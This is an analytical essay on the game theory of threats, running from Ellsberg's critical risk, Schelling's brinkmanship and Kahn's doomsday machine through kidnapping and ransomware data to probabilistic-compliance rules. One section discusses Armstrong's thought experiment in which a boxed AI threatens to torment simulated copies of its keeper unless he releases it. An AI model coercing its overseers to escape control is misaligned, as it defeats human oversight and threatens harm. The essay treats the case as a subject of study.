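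A few months later Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who would later leak the Pentagon Papers, used the robbery in a series of public lectures on coercion. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells the story and works through the arithmetic. The moves are the same as in the extortion game, and Ellsberg wanted to know how likely punishment has to be before the target should give in.

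### The critical risk

Complying loses the target d. If r is the chance of punishment after a refusal, refusing loses rH on average. The two losses are equal when

r = d/H,

which Ellsberg called the critical risk. The target should comply if it thinks punishment is more likely than that, and refuse if it thinks punishment is less likely. Casselman puts the loss from complying at 20 and the loss from punishment at 100, which gives a critical risk of one in five.

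With d at 10, the critical risk is 10% when H is 100 and 0.001% when H is a million, so a bigger threat can work with less credibility. The same fraction, d/H, appeared earlier as the limit on how often a refuser can suffer the harm before refusing becomes the worse policy. But Ellsberg's target is making a single decision about a threat already received, so the rule doesn't account for the further threats that a habit of complying might attract.

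The woman in the bank could expect a much heavier penalty for maiming the teller than for robbing him, which makes her threat less plausible. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make such a threat more plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler really was irrational. All four methods take some effort, but they take less when H is large, and when the critical risk is only 0.001%, a nervous victim may not need any persuasion.

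A threatener may prefer to use this advantage to demand more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that makes a demand without knowing how much its opponent is willing to suffer. The opponent either accepts or fights a war that harms both. More powerful states demand more and run a greater risk of refusal, so they may be no more likely to get what they want without a war. In 1939 Stalin demanded bases and territory from Finland, believing that the Finns wouldn't dare to resist. They refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In Ellsberg's terms, a threatener who raises H from 100 to a million and d from 10 to 100,000 leaves the critical risk at 10%.

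A target with weapons of its own can also attack first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defines a critical risk for this decision too. It is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking. Suppose they rate peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100 (invented figures). They prefer to strike if they think an American attack is more than 40% likely. The United States then puts missiles in Europe that would make being struck first much worse for them, at −200. Striking first still rates about −40, because the missiles are unprotected and a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them. The critical risk falls to 20%, and a false alarm is more likely to start a war. A threatener who adds to the harm it can do may therefore give the target a stronger reason to attack and disarm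 it, even before anyone has refused a demand.

### Threatening a chance of disaster

A nuclear power that attacks another can expect to suffer enormous damage in return, which makes its threats hard to believe. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* how such threats can still work. If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, because it may then tip over even if he never decides to drown anyone. The companion can end the danger by rowing.

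The threatener must give up some control for such a threat to work. A government that says it may retaliate admits that it may not, and its opponent can guess which it will prefer when the time comes. Schelling's ideal device is a little black box containing a roulette wheel, with a known chance each day of starting a total war, which nobody can stop until the other side complies. If the chance were 1% a week, the total risk of war would reach about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

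Let π be the chance that a refusal leads to disaster. A target who knows π has reason to comply if π is above d/H, so the smallest effective threat is set by Ellsberg's critical risk. (Schelling writes it as 1/(1 + X), on a scale where complying costs the target 1 and disaster costs it 1 + X.) The threat may still fail. The threatener may have misjudged the target, or the message may not get through, or the target may be unable to comply. If P is the chance of a failure like this, the threatener expects to gain

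(1 − P)g − Pπc.

The expected cost of failure shrinks as π falls, so the threatener does best with the smallest π that still frightens the target.

Suppose each side would lose a million in the disaster, and g and d are both 10. If disaster is certain to follow a refusal, the break-even compliance probability p* is 99.999%, and almost nobody would make the threat. If π is just over 0.001%, a refusal makes each side lose just over 10 on average instead of a million, and p* falls to about 50%. As Schelling notes, lowering the probability reduces both sides' expected losses in proportion.

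However large H is, the refuser's expected loss πH stays just above d when the threatener chooses the smallest π that works. The refuser still suffers all of H if the disaster happens. So if the threatener has a lot to lose, its own caution can keep the refuser's expected loss bounded as the threatened harm grows.

A threatener with little to lose has no such motive. If c is 0.01 and H is a million, cutting π from certainty to 0.001% saves the threatener about a cent per refusal and the refuser almost a million. The threatener may even have a reason to keep π high. Schelling's calculation assumes that P doesn't depend on π. He compares this to a world where some burglars steal for money and respond to the odds of punishment, while others steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars instead vary by degrees in how easily they are deterred, every increase in π deters a few more of them.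 A threatener who can punish for a cent will then make punishment as certain as it can.

Schelling also saw that there may be little to discourage oversized threats. Someone who promises too much has to give too much when the promise works. But a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so one that is too big is likely to be "superfluous rather than costly". The price of equipment can affect which threat someone makes. If tear gas is frightening enough and costs less than a grenade, the threatener will choose tear gas. If grenades are cheaper, he has a reason to threaten the greater harm.

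Accidents give some threateners another reason for restraint. A watchdog that bites burglars may also bite passers-by, and Schelling supposes that the chance of such an accident is a fixed fraction of π. Suppose the fraction is a tenth in the example where each side loses a million in a disaster. With π at 0.001%, the threatener loses an average of 1 to accidents, out of its gain of 10. With π at 100%, it loses an average of 100,000. If the threatener doesn't share in the disaster, accidents hardly affect it, but they matter to a target who has complied. If one threat in a thousand goes off after the target complies, and H is a million, the target loses an expected 1,000 on top of the demand.

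Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster, and models differ on how much it achieves. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) study an aggressor who demands concessions from a weaker party by threatening war, when neither side can make binding commitments. They find that the aggressor's bargaining power rises dramatically if it can take visible actions that might lead to war. Hwang (2024), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, explains why brinkmanship often fails when the two sides have to keep bargaining. A party that gives in shows that it is weak and receives worse offers from then on, so it is reluctant to give in at all. It may do even better by setting a threshold at the start and automatically rejecting every offer below it without looking at the offer. This resembles a policy of refusing threats, but in Hwang's model a rejected offer only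 leaves both sides with nothing for that round, a loss a bargainer can bear many times. If a single refusal could destroy everything the bargainer had, building the same reputation would be much more dangerous.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined the largest threat anyone could make with weapons, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. He asked the reader to assume that it could be built for about $10 billion. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the United States, and it would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) reprints an extract that makes clear Kahn was almost caricaturing the strategic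 thinking of his day and didn't want anyone to build the machine.

Kahn thought that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable (Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). The doomsday machine would be hard to beat on the first three, and it would also be cheap for what it did. At $10 billion, it would cost a little over three dollars for each of the roughly three billion people then alive. In an extract from his memoir published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg recalls that Kahn expected such a device to be relatively cheap because its owner could keep it at home. It would kill everyone wherever it went off, so it wouldn't need a missile to carry it.

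Kahn rejected the machine mainly because it would be impossible to control. Even if it gave deterrence the best chance of working, a failure would kill too many people, too automatically. Putting leaders in charge of the trigger wouldn't solve this, since he doubted that any country would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. An opponent might also find the machine more provocative than an attack. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or come close to surrendering, than buy one.

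He also considered a version for winning smaller disputes, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its owner would publish a list of everything the Soviets were forbidden to do, and its computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a list of their own. Kahn observed that the two lists would almost certainly conflict, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

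The machine's $10 billion price is k, the cost of making the threat, and it would be no higher if the Earth had ten times as many people. The execution cost c, by contrast, is what the owner would lose if the machine fired, including its entire population. By almost any reckoning c is close to H, so Baumann's threat ratio t is about 1. The owner can disregard c only if the machine is certain never to fire. If errors and misjudgements gave it one chance in a thousand of firing each year, the expected toll would be three million deaths a year, many of them in the owner's own country.

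People seem to take this risk seriously. Kahn described a choice between a deterrent that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people preferred the second. A human in charge might hold back after an attack. Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that making the best of a bad situation might make more sense than revenge. The computer removes the doubt about whether the threat would be carried out, along with the last chance to avoid incurring c.

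A doomsday machine would also kill people outside the two sides. Kahn estimated that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people didn't regard the Cold War as their quarrel, and he argued against threatening them with near annihilation over it. He also described a Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement under which the two sides would automatically destroy each other if deterrence failed. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. It would spare bystanders in principle, but it would still destroy its owner's country.

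How reassuring this is depends on who might own such a machine. Kahn thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would not acquire one because both had so much to lose. He also foresaw countries becoming rich and technically able while remaining "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". The machine would be just as destructive in their hands, but their leaders might value what they stood to lose much less. How much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat depends on what it values, and that loss won't necessarily rise with the harm to others.

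### Threatening copies of the target

In a 2010 thought experiment, Stuart Armstrong imagined a threatener who wouldn't suffer from the harm. An AI that can only compute and exchange text with its keeper wants him to let it out. It says that unless he does, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torment each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that every copy will begin in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and that only the copies who refuse will suffer. Then it asks how certain he is that he is the original.

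The story contains two threats, one to the copies and one to the keeper himself. If the keeper cares about the copies as he would about other people, H grows in proportion to their number, and three million copies would suffer three billion years of torment in total. If he cares only about himself, the threat's force depends on the chance that he is a copy. With N copies and one original, all with the same experiences, a natural estimate of that chance is N/(N + 1). This is 99% for 99 copies and about 99.99997% for three million, so the threatener soon gains very little by adding more. It would have to make the torment longer to frighten a selfish keeper further.

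The philosopher Adam Elga had earlier defended this way of estimating with a story in which a villain, Dr. Evil, learns from a message that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender. Elga was discussing what Dr. Evil should believe and do once the message has arrived. Someone choosing a policy in advance would also ask whether anybody would bother to duplicate a villain known never to surrender.

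Many readers answered Armstrong's AI this way. They would shut it down at once, and any system able to simulate them would predict that. This is a strong reply to the threat against the keeper himself. To make him doubt whether he is the original, the AI must be able to copy his mind, and it could then run the copy to find out whether the threat will work. The reply is weaker if the keeper cares about strangers. The AI doesn't need to know much about him to threaten to torment simulated people who resemble nobody in particular, so it could easily misjudge what he will do.

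Others doubted that the AI would follow through after a refusal, since tormenting the copies would use computing time it could spend on its next attempt. It would also have trouble proving through a text screen that the copies existed, so it might as well bluff. These are good reasons to think the threat is probably empty, but even a small chance that it is real may matter. Suppose the keeper considers letting the AI out as bad as three million years of torment. If the AI threatens three billion years, his critical risk is 0.1%. An AI that loses so little by following through could also easily commit itself to doing so, for instance with a program that torments the copies unless the keeper opens the box. Or it could start the copies before he decides and torment each one when it refuses, so that switching the machine off would come too late for some of them.

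Time and hardware limit this particular threat. If the keeper needs ten seconds to reach the switch, the machine would have to run human minds at a combined rate of about 10 quadrillion times normal speed to complete three billion years of experience before then. A short conversation also seems to provide far too little information to reconstruct a mind. But these defences depend on the keeper controlling the machine, and they would not work against a threatener that was already free and had its own hardware.

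Giving in might not protect anyone either. It could raise the chance of the harm, because once free, the AI could obtain far more computing power and carry out the same threat on a larger scale. Armstrong also asked readers to consider an AI that they knew to be trustworthy by design, which would take away the disbelief that protects people from Pascal's mugger. One reader answered that an AI whose word people could trust would do better to promise to be benevolent, and that its choice to threaten instead was evidence of how it would behave once free.

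A more elaborate proposal was for the keeper to commit to simulating many copies of himself in the same position, if he ever had the means, and rewarding those who refused. Someone who couldn't tell which copy he was would then have more reason to refuse. The defence requires the keeper to have more computing power than the threatener, and it fails for anyone who thinks torment is much worse than happiness is good. It also doesn't help the copies that the threatener torments.

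Threatening something in return would be difficult. Bob's second button protected him because it destroyed money that Alice wanted to keep. People discussing Armstrong's story considered an AI that wanted only to make paperclips, so no amount of simulated suffering would deter it. Somebody could threaten to melt its paperclips, but would have to reach them first, whereas the AI can create victims in its own hardware. The harm it can threaten is limited only by the computing power it can obtain, while Kahn's machine could kill only people who were alive.

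The three threats therefore differ in what the threatener must spend or lose. A nuclear power may need little extra equipment to make a bigger threat, but it usually loses more by carrying out a more harmful one, because the other side can hit back. Kahn's machine has a fixed price, and its owner loses nearly everything if it is fired. Once the hardware exists, threatening to harm simulated victims takes almost no further resources. Carrying out the threat takes about twice as much computing for twice as many victims, but the resources needed can still be very small compared with the harm.

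That small rise is enough to keep the expected harm per threat below the earlier ceiling of g × t, if the AI's forecasts are right on average. Suppose the AI's demand is worth $1,000 to it and a year of simulated torment costs it one cent. The expected harm per threat then stays below 100,000 years of torment, however many copies the AI threatens to create. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the ceiling rises to a million years.

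## Hostages and ransomware: what public refusal has achieved

In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. At a press conference, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news, and within hours they murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer to one question became general American policy, according to Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*

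For half a century, some governments have publicly refused to pay kidnappers, and many firms now refuse to pay criminals who lock their computer files. Their experience offers some evidence on whether being known to refuse deters threats, although nobody has ever had to refuse a threat backed by a doomsday machine.

### When a pledge should work

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the moves. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance θ that a kidnapping fails. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they capture someone, the government concedes or refuses. In the symbols of the extortion game, with a few additions, the four endings are:

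| Ending | Terrorists | Government |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| The attack fails | −f | −a |
| The attack succeeds and the government concedes | +g | −d |
| The attack succeeds and the government refuses | b | −H |

The government also pays for its protection in every case. A failed attack costs the terrorists f and does damage a. The term b is what they get from holding a hostage when nobody concedes. It is negative if the hostage is only a burden to them, and positive if they value the publicity enough. If p is the chance of a concession, they attack when

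(1 − θ)[pg + (1 − p)b] − θf > 0.

Suppose terrorists gain 10 from a concession (g = 10), lose 5 if their attempt fails (f = 5), and lose 1 if they take hostages but the government refuses to concede (b = −1). If one attempt in ten fails, terrorists who are certain of a refusal expect to lose 1.4, so they don't attack. They attack once they think the chance of a concession is above 14%. But if publicity raises b to 2, they expect to gain 1.3 even from a government that never concedes, and that government can deter them only by making more than 29% of their attempts fail.

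Sandler and Arce list four conditions for the pledge to work. The terrorists must believe it and have nothing to gain except concessions. The government must know in advance what losses a refusal would bring, and it must spend enough on protection. They doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. In a later chapter, *Terrorism* (2007), they count at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold.

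The harm from refusing is a particular problem because the government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostage will be. Let R be what it loses by breaking its word, including by encouraging later kidnappers. It will prefer to concede whenever H exceeds d + R. If d is 20 and R is 30, it will hold firm over a hostage whose death would be a loss of 40, but give in over one whose death would be a loss of 60. If kidnappers are equally likely to capture either, the chance of a concession is 50%, whatever the government has announced. The kidnappers may also be able to choose the more valuable hostage.

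This has happened to governments that were strongly committed to refusing. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three Americans, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. A constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for leaders who concede could raise R and so make such a pledge more credible. But if R is fixed, a threatener who can increase H freely can always make it exceed R and break the pledge.

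### Concessions and later kidnappings

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler make the best-known statistical case for refusing. They studied kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Their model assumes that the number of kidnappings in each period varies randomly around an underlying rate, which can change abruptly, as it might when a war begins. They then estimated how terrorists' success in earlier negotiations affected the number of later kidnappings. These successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period.

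*Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports Sandler's own summary that a government that gives in to get one person back will have roughly one more taken. The effect is large and fits the theory, but it is hard to be sure that the concessions caused all of it. Governments don't concede at random, and a powerful group might be good at both extracting payments and capturing more people. Allowing for sudden changes in the underlying rate deals with some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

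The estimate also concerns what happens after a concession, which isn't quite the same as what happens after a pledge. Terrorists still kidnapped Americans and Britons for publicity. The United States had 84 victims from 2001 onwards, more than any other country, though Sandler thinks it would have had many more if it had paid.

Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since the early 1970s, is not convinced that the pledge deters anyone. He counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year, which is too few to show a clear effect. Early research at RAND found little connection between a government's policy and later kidnappings. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay made none, and Argentina's government refused while companies there paid huge ransoms. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, apparently because the authorities had suppressed the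 groups responsible, often brutally.

Jenkins thinks, with some hesitation, that the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing prevents it. Paying could encourage kidnapping even if a government's refusal doesn't prevent it, because somebody else is often still free to pay. The American policy never stopped families or employers from paying ransoms, and other governments have made concessions to free American hostages. Unknown kidnappers carried out 118 of the 356 abductions, and most of them appear to have been criminal gangs looking for cash. Such gangs could profit from an American hostage even if the president refused to pay.

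Refusal can also shift the threat to other people. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Protection can have a similar effect. Sandler and Arce note that terrorists immediately switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people after airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973. A country that counted only attacks on its officials or airliners would overestimate what it had prevented.

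### What refusal costs the hostages

The critics' strongest evidence is how hostages fare after capture. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Captors murdered 90 of them, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, but none of its four American hostages survived.

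New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. France, which has paid ransoms, had 143 hostages, and Britain, which has a strict policy of refusal, had 137. The two countries have similar populations, so this comparison gives little sign that refusal greatly reduces hostage-taking. The United States, which also has a policy of refusal, had fewer hostages relative to its population, with 225 from about five times as many people. But population is a poor measure of how many journalists, soldiers and aid workers a country has in dangerous places, so neither comparison can settle whether refusal works as a deterrent.

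Governments also seem to break their pledges when kidnappers hold their own citizens. Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, points to significant evidence of this and names France, Spain and Switzerland as the worst reported offenders in Europe. If kidnappers know this, they will take any government's promise to refuse less seriously.

Refusal could reduce kidnappings and still leave more hostages dead or captive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that kidnappers take 100 people from a country that makes concessions, and that refusing would eliminate the full 87% increase at the top of Brandt and colleagues' estimated range. Kidnappers would then take about 53 people. In New America's data, 43% of American hostages died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. At those rates, about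 23 of the 53 would die, remain captive or be unaccounted for under refusal, compared with 19 of the 100 under concessions.

The policy shouldn't be decided on these numbers alone. American hostages may have fared worse partly because their captors were especially hostile to the United States, and the calculation leaves out anyone later killed in attacks funded by ransoms. But it does show that counting kidnappings isn't enough to judge a policy of refusal. When refusal fails, the harm falls on the hostages, who usually had no say in the pledge.

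### Ransomware, where another attack costs little

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals then offer to sell the key. If the victim refuses, they can carry out the threat simply by keeping the key, which takes almost no effort. Another attack may take only another batch of emails. In this respect, ransomware is much closer than kidnapping to a threat that takes little effort to make, although the harm to any one victim has a limit.

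Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapt Lapan and Sandler's game to this crime. A victim who values the files more than the ransom C will pay once the attack has succeeded. If a failed attack costs the criminals F, defences deter them only by stopping at least

C / (F + C)

of attacks. With a ransom of $10,000 and a failed attack costing $1, defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. The criminals need the remaining chance of success to be only F/(F + C), which is the break-even probability p* with F in place of c. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that only near-perfect protection would deter attacks, and they think this is unlikely.

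They also adapt an older model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which the victim can make a counter-offer. The lower the offer, the more likely the criminals are to destroy the files in a fit of aggression, up to a probability α if the victim offers nothing. When there is no risk of arrest, the criminals' best demand is

α / (1 + α) × W,

where W is what the files are worth to the victim. If W is $100,000 and α is one half, they should ask for about $33,000. If α is zero they can't get anything, because the victim knows that they would accept any offer, however small. The ransom rises in proportion to W, so criminals have good reason to look for victims with more to lose.

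The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen sharply. The blockchain research company Chainalysis puts it at 78.9% in 2022 and 72.2% in 2023, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. It was about 63% in 2024, though Computing and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* give slightly different figures, and about 28% in 2025.

Total ransomware payments hardly changed from 2024 to 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's 2025 total as about $820 million, which the company expected to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Chainalysis's 2024 total had risen in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. The number of attacks claimed by criminals rose by 50%, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's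 *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

If the claimed attacks are a fair guide, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, and those who did paid considerably more. This doesn't look much like deterrence. The average income from an attack fell, but an attack could still be very profitable. If another attack costs a gang $100 and a payment brings in the 2025 median, the gang breaks even when about one victim in 600 pays, and in fact more than one in four did. A lower payment rate might even lead a gang to attack more victims to maintain its income.

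Refusal may still have an effect, since attacks might have risen even faster if more victims had paid. Several other things were changing too. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) gives official American figures showing that payments fell by a third to $734 million in 2024, while incidents fell by only 2%. It suggests that American and British police action against two ransomware groups may explain the drop in payments.

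Some victims refuse because they have backups. That makes them less profitable, but their refusal is little evidence of what they would do if they were desperate. Others have learned not to trust the criminals. Cartwright and colleagues mention the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which spread the belief that paying was pointless. The criminals have also changed their methods. They now contact a victim's customers and employees, and they search stolen data for material that makes their threats more effective. A backup restores the files but can't stop anyone from publishing them. The higher median payment may reflect these tactics, or a shift towards richer victims.

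### Why individual refusal isn't enough

A ransomware victim that pays recovers its own files but makes attacks on everyone else more profitable. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models this as a game in which several firms face attacks over many periods, and each firm's decision to pay raises the future risk to all of them.

Suppose one of 1,000 similar firms can pay $100,000 to avoid losing $500,000. Paying saves it $400,000 but encourages five more attacks on firms chosen at random, each of which costs its victim $100,000. Those attacks cost $500,000 in total, more than the first firm saved, but its own expected share is only $500. Each firm would therefore pay when attacked, although they would all do better if they agreed not to pay.

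Cartwright and colleagues point out that this differs from Lapan and Sandler's original case. A government that faces the same kidnappers repeatedly bears the consequences of its own concessions, so it has a reason to consider them that separate firms mostly lack. The problem reappears between governments, however, when one country's ransom funds the kidnapping of another's citizens.

Refusing to pay may do little to protect a firm. If criminals can't tell refusers from payers before they attack, they will attack both equally often, and the refuser will suffer the harm without deterring anyone. If they can tell, a reputation for refusing protects the firm, but the criminals may attack someone else instead. When attacks are cheap, nearly everyone must refuse to make them unprofitable. In the example of the $100 attack, even a 99% refusal rate wouldn't do so.

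Governments can enforce collective refusal by banning payments. In July 2025 the British government said that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, and would require other businesses to notify it if they intended to pay. Ransomware could remain profitable because most private firms would be free to pay. The ban could still protect hospitals and councils if criminals check whom they are attacking. But Chainalysis describes the criminals as highly opportunistic, exploiting exposed systems as they find them, which suggests that many may not check.

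The history of kidnapping gives some reason for caution about banning ransom payments. Italy and Colombia both did so for a time, with little apparent effect, according to Jenkins. He warns that a ban might drive negotiations underground, and that many people would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save someone. A ban on ransomware payments would be similarly hard to enforce against a hospital with patients in danger. Cartwright and colleagues suggest subsidies for backups and better security, because one firm's precautions can protect others too. These subsidies reduce what criminals can threaten or make attacks harder, without requiring anyone to accept a terrible loss for the sake of future victims.

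### From ordinary harms to extreme ones

All this evidence comes from harms that a society can survive many times. A typical ransomware recovery costs $1.7 million, according to the security company Sophos' survey *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). A government can lose a hostage and still refuse the next kidnapper, but nobody could build a reputation for refusing if each refusal might lead to a billion deaths. The kidnapping record also suggests that governments are most likely to abandon a pledge when the harm is unusually large, so their firmness over ordinary hostages is weak evidence of how they would respond to a much larger threat.

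The threateners in these cases are also bad at predicting who will give in. Kidnappers have to guess from a hostage's nationality or from what a government did last time, and ransomware gangs may know almost nothing about a victim in advance. A disappointing record for public pledges therefore counts against relying on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with threateners like these, but it doesn't refute the argument.

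Ransomware is the more worrying precedent because its costs are most like those of a threat that is cheap to make. Most victims refused to pay in 2025, and claimed attacks still rose by half. If each attack did a million times as much damage and cost the criminals the same, victims who refused could expect to lose about a million times as much.

A target facing an extreme threat might have one advantage over these firms. If it is the only party able to meet the demand, the chance of compliance depends on its policy alone, and others can't keep the threat worthwhile by giving in. The target would still have to be very convincing in its refusal, since even a slight chance of compliance can justify a threat that takes little effort to make.

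## Giving in with a chosen probability

An agent that always gives in to threats attracts more of them, but one that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a threatener misjudges it. An agent might do better by giving in some of the time, often enough to avoid much of the harm but not quite often enough to make the threat worthwhile. Yudkowsky describes this policy in *planecrash*, a work of fiction in which children learn it by dividing 12 jellychips. If one child proposes to keep seven and hand over five, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than the six chips an equal split would bring. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends the rule from unfair offers to threats.

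### Dividing ten dollars

Economists study this kind of division with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who judges each offer on its own takes any offer, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder known to reject everything below $5 will usually get $5. But if the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer honestly thinks $4.99 is, the proposer offers $4.99, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

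Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), suggests a compromise. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a smaller offer q with probability

5/(10 − q), raised to the power of 1.01.

Without the exponent, a proposer who made a low offer of q dollars would keep 10 − q with probability 5/(10 − q), for an expected payoff of exactly $5. The exponent lowers the probability slightly, so that each step away from a fair offer reduces the proposer's expected payoff by a few cents at most. The responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability just under 5/6 and an offer of $1 with probability just under 5/9.

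The table compares this rule with how people behaved in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Rule: chance of acceptance | Rule: proposer expects | Rule: responder expects | People: chance of acceptance | People: proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
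| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with 90% probability, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one in 14 responders is a pushover, a proposer who can't tell the two kinds apart does better by offering everybody $3 than by offering $5. The other responders then have a reason to reject low offers more often than the rule requires.

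The idea goes back to a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, in which Yudkowsky considered two agents who get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they fail to agree. One thinks 12 each is fair. The other thinks it should get 13 and the first agent 11. Accepting 11 would reward anyone who held that opinion, or pretended to. Yudkowsky proposed settling on something like 10 and 11 instead. Both agents do better than 8, but the one who asked for 13 gets less than the 12 it could have had.

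A commenter suggested accepting the split of 11 and 13 with 80% probability. The demanding agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12. Yudkowsky called this exploitable, because an agent would lose nothing by demanding too much. A slightly lower probability fixes this and gives the later form of the rule.

All these schemes waste something on purpose. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining method can both avoid waste and give the parties no reason to lie about what they want. He wanted to waste as little as possible while still removing the incentive to lie.

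### Swerving 97 times in 100

Samin applies the same procedure to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 100 each. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses anything. Samin takes the fair value of the game to be 2 for each driver, which is each driver's average result if a coin toss decides who swerves.

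Now suppose that one driver refuses to toss the coin and commits to driving straight on. If the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects

5p − 100(1 − p).

The committed driver expects less than 2 as long as p, the probability that the other driver swerves, is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects 1.85 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The other driver expects to lose 3.97, which is worse than gaining 2 but much better than losing 100 for certain.

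Samin concludes that an agent can give in to most threats of this kind without giving anyone a reason to make them. A comment on *review planecrash* goes further and defines not responding to a threat as making sure the other party can't expect more than its fair share. By that definition, a driver who swerves 97 times in 100 isn't responding to the threat.

### If only one driver minds the crash

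Both of Samin's drivers lose a lot in a crash. The rule gives a very different answer if only the target does, although Samin doesn't work through such a case. Suppose the committed driver loses 1 in a crash and the target loses 1,000,000, with everything else the same, including the fair value of 2. The committed driver then expects 5p − (1 − p), which is less than 2 only if p is below 50%, so the target has to drive straight on slightly more than half the time. If the committed driver goes straight on anyway, the target expects to lose about 500,000.

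The break-even point still doesn't depend on the size of the target's loss, so the rule would give the same result whether the target stood to lose 100 or a trillion in the crash.

The same reasoning gives a general result for the extortion game. Here the threatener's fair share is zero, which is what it gets if it leaves the target alone. If making the threat is free and the threatener follows through on every refusal, the target can comply with any probability below p*, the break-even point c/(g + c). It then suffers H the rest of the time, so its expected harm from each threat is at least

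gH / (g + c).

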